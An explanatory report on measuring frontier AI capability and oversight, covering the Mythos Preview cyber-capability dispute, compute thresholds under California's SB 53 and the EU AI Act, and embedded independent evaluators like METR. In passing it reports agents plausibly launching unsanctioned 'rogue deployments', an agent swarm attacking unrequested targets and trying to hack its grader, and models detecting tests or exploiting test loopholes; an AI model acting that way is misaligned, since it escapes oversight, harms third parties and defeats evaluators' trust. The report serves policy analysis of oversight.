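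Technical staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they were without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up AI progress less than twofold, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. Those figures imply that the fourfold gain made progress roughly 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's estimate, which Kwa used, would give 2.1 times, so the result depends heavily on the exponent relating researchers' output to research speed, which nobody knows well. Anthropic also followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind.

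Trials in biology found a modest gain. Twelve biologists used Mythos Preview to write a laboratory protocol for work with a virus, and their protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18. The average was 6.6 for ten people using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for ten using the older Opus 4.5. Since people using Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than those using the newer Opus 4.6, a difference of about one error may come from chance or from changes in the trial. In a separate exercise that required original plans, expert graders found the results consistent with those of earlier models.

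### The dispute over the jump

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws with little human help. The company had some interest in making its product sound powerful, but withholding it from most customers also meant giving up sales. Sceptics argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on many tests, without any disaster.

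*How good is Mythos?* quantified that case about four weeks after the announcement. It fitted trends to earlier models' scores on AISI's tests, a Microsoft benchmark for detecting attacks, and CyberGym. The combined results put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. GPT-5.5 was also four to five times cheaper per token, so it might have done better on an equal budget.

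In a June review, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and reached a different answer. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Two things explain most of the disagreement. AISI and Microsoft had first tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, but Glasswing members received a much stronger version in April. The May analysis also came out before the results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. It treated CyberGym as unsaturated and as its strongest evidence against a large jump, but Epoch considers CyberGym essentially saturated.

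Epoch has the stronger argument on exploit development, but its estimate of a seven-month lead is uncertain. The estimate depends largely on new benchmarks that nearly all older models fail, which leaves little evidence of where those benchmarks belong on a scale. Analysts also date Mythos Preview from its announcement, but other models from their public release. Claude Fable 5, a slightly stronger model, reached the public two months after that announcement. Counting from then would cut the lead in exploit development to about five months and remove the one- or two-month lead in general ability. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage there was mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

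Later models suggest that the gain was real but was not followed by ever larger ones. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on AECI, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic described this as the old trend "shifted up" by one jump, with no further acceleration. Mythos 5 performed about as well as its predecessor on AISI's hacking tests, although it failed to finish "Cooling Tower". Scores on ExploitBench, which showed the jump clearly in May, are now also too close to the maximum to show further gains.

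### What users would have noticed

Exploit tests, open-ended research tasks and long simulated attacks showed the gain most clearly, all of which left room for a stronger model to do better. Cybench could not have shown it, CyberGym could show only a little of it, and the staff survey was too small and vague to show it reliably. Public usage records could not have shown it either, because the public had no access to the model.

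If Anthropic had released the model, most people would probably have noticed a change in its manner before a change in its ability. Staff who chatted with it found it warmer, funnier, less inclined to flatter and sometimes hard to follow. The model would have needed about 31 questions to get one more right than Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, whose questions are much harder than those most people ask, and over 60 on MMMLU.

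Early testers could leave the model alone with jobs lasting many hours, and some were doing so for the first time. But Anthropic found the benefits "less clear" when people worked with it step by step, and some of those users thought it was too slow. Programmers would therefore have been divided over the model, which could seem like a major advance to those who gave it whole jobs and a slower version of the old one to those who made one small request at a time.

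Few users would have tried to build a browser exploit, the task on which the gain was largest. Those who tried it with Fable 5 in June would not have seen the gain, because Opus 4.8 answered those requests.

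## What outside evaluators and governments can see

Outsiders can test released models, read what companies publish, and demand whatever a law or contract entitles them to. Companies normally keep pretraining loss, internal test results and records of research work private. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and during that time regulators and independent researchers could learn about its hacking ability only if Anthropic chose to tell them.

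### Models with no public users

Some models never reach the public. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses one that Anthropic's August report called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers, while Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have withheld it because it was specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help others move faster.

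The August report covered events only up to 15 July. A delay like that matters more when models improve quickly. If the longest time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% in one month and 68% in three.

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, but the model can still cause harm if someone steals it or if agents running on it act without permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It didn't think the agents could have made these deployments very hard to stop.

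### Training compute as a warning sign

Lawmakers need some way to decide which models deserve attention before anyone has tested them. California and the European Union both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

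California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and places it in the category of models with systemic risk, which carries the strictest duties. The model in the example is therefore above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

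A company can estimate training compute before training begins. The figure doesn't depend on how well anyone elicits the model's abilities, and the model can't lower it by sandbagging. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

However, compute measures the computation used to train a model, and its relation to ability keeps changing. In his December post, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the figure includes training after pretraining, so California's broad definition of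 training doesn't put these models above the threshold.

SB 53 may still cover some of Anthropic's strongest models. Someone replying to backslashN pointed out that "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models to have exceeded the threshold, and guessed that some of the Opus models were the ones below it. Outsiders can't check because Anthropic hasn't published a figure for each model.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks lawmakers could miss capable models if they rely only on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models, which suggests that the training compute of some of them falls between the two.

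Any fixed threshold will miss more models as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year, a model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year, below California's threshold, and about 5.6 × 10²⁴ after three years, below Europe's. backslashN worries about the same problem in proposed international agreements, some of which assume that inspectors could find dangerous training by monitoring large computing clusters.

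Neither threshold counts the computing power a model uses after release, although AISI found that a larger computing budget during testing changes how capable a model appears. A threshold also can't reveal a jump in capability between two models on the same side of it. It is useful for deciding which models to examine, but it doesn't replace the examination.

### What each law covers

The table assumes a developer with annual revenue above $500 million, the point at which SB 53's fullest duties begin.

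| Model | California's SB 53 | Strictest duties in the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Released, 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Covered |
| Released, 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Not covered | Covered |
| Released, 5 × 10²⁴ operations, but unusually capable | Not covered | Covered if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it |
| Used only inside the company, 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Confidential risk summaries | Probably not covered unless the company plans to put it on the market |

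Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, as well as a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model. Deployment means making the model available to a third party for use. Sharing a model with selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, therefore counts, but use by the company's own staff does not.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to announcement in six weeks, so a model could go through both stages between two summaries.

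Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. McCandlish said relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

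Even with a lower threshold, SB 53 might not cover such an incident. If a hack injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, the developer generally has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A large gain in capability is not an incident under this definition.

The law also protects certain employees who tell the state's Attorney General or federal authorities about serious dangers, which could reveal a hidden problem. The thresholds may change, because California requires its Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

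The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power to investigate. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, request access to a model through the developer's interface or to its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

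The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations because of its abilities, which California's definition doesn't allow. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's powers are therefore weakest over unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

### When regulators do the testing

Outside evaluators who are allowed to test a model may still get inaccurate results. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes an "evaluation gap": pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. It also says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

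A test can overstate a model's usefulness or, with a poor scaffold, understate its ability. A regulator looking for dangerous abilities should worry more about a score that is too low, because a model could then be released without enough safeguards.

Regulators also need enough time and staff. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June for the United States to require AI models to be tested for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have little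 effect unless CAISI could evaluate every new frontier model on time.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some evidence exists only inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only direct evidence from developers can. In September, Anthropic published measurements of the share of its research done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These are useful, but Anthropic chose what to measure and made the measurements itself.

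In his September essay, Amodei conceded a similar point about the company's long safety reports. Ball quotes him as writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that legislation provide for independent evaluators inside AI companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that these evaluators would have "employee-like access". Amodei also proposed risk assessments, testing and audits, speed limits on AI improving itself, and measures to pace AI development as a whole.

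Anthropic had already begun a voluntary version. In October it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that SecureBio and Accenture are also working as evaluators. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where government examiners work inside the banks they supervise.

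After seeing additional internal material, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion of very low risk, although METR agreed with that conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. Someone with only the published report could have noticed gaps in the argument but couldn't have checked that evidence.

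### Who controls what the evaluators can publish

Deeper access helps the evaluators directly, but the public still depends on what they are allowed to publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Its reasons for secrecy are partly sound, since details of a training method could help a rival build a stronger model and details of an attack could help criminals. But Anthropic could also use this power to hide an embarrassing fact. METR was at least able to disclose that its study of Anthropic's research was heavily redacted.

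The pilot behind the Frontier Risk Report offered weaker protection. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out, as long as it had not yet approved the release of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. METR says its need for good working relationships affected these choices, but it stands by the conclusions.

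In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the standards for financial auditors would disqualify some METR staff from assessing Anthropic.

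The objection about authority is the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its examiners after an unwelcome report, but Anthropic could end a voluntary arrangement. METR's published criticisms show that it can disagree with the company, which is evidence that the arrangement isn't only for show, but METR could still lose its access after a finding that threatened an important release. A legal right of access would solve that problem, though the evaluators would still need enough people with the right expertise.

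Critics also accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. Amodei (2026) acknowledges the accusation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A large company may favour rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or evaluators it already knows well. Anthropic's proposed 10²⁵ threshold is some evidence against a purely selfish motive, because McCandlish thinks it could affect Anthropic more than most developers. He reasons that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, so more of them fall below the current threshold. But he doesn't know how much compute rivals use, which they don't publish.

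Public funding could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. METR receives model access and tokens from several of the developers it evaluates. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. A government could also choose the evaluators and settle disputes over redactions, so that the company being evaluated no longer makes the final decision on either.
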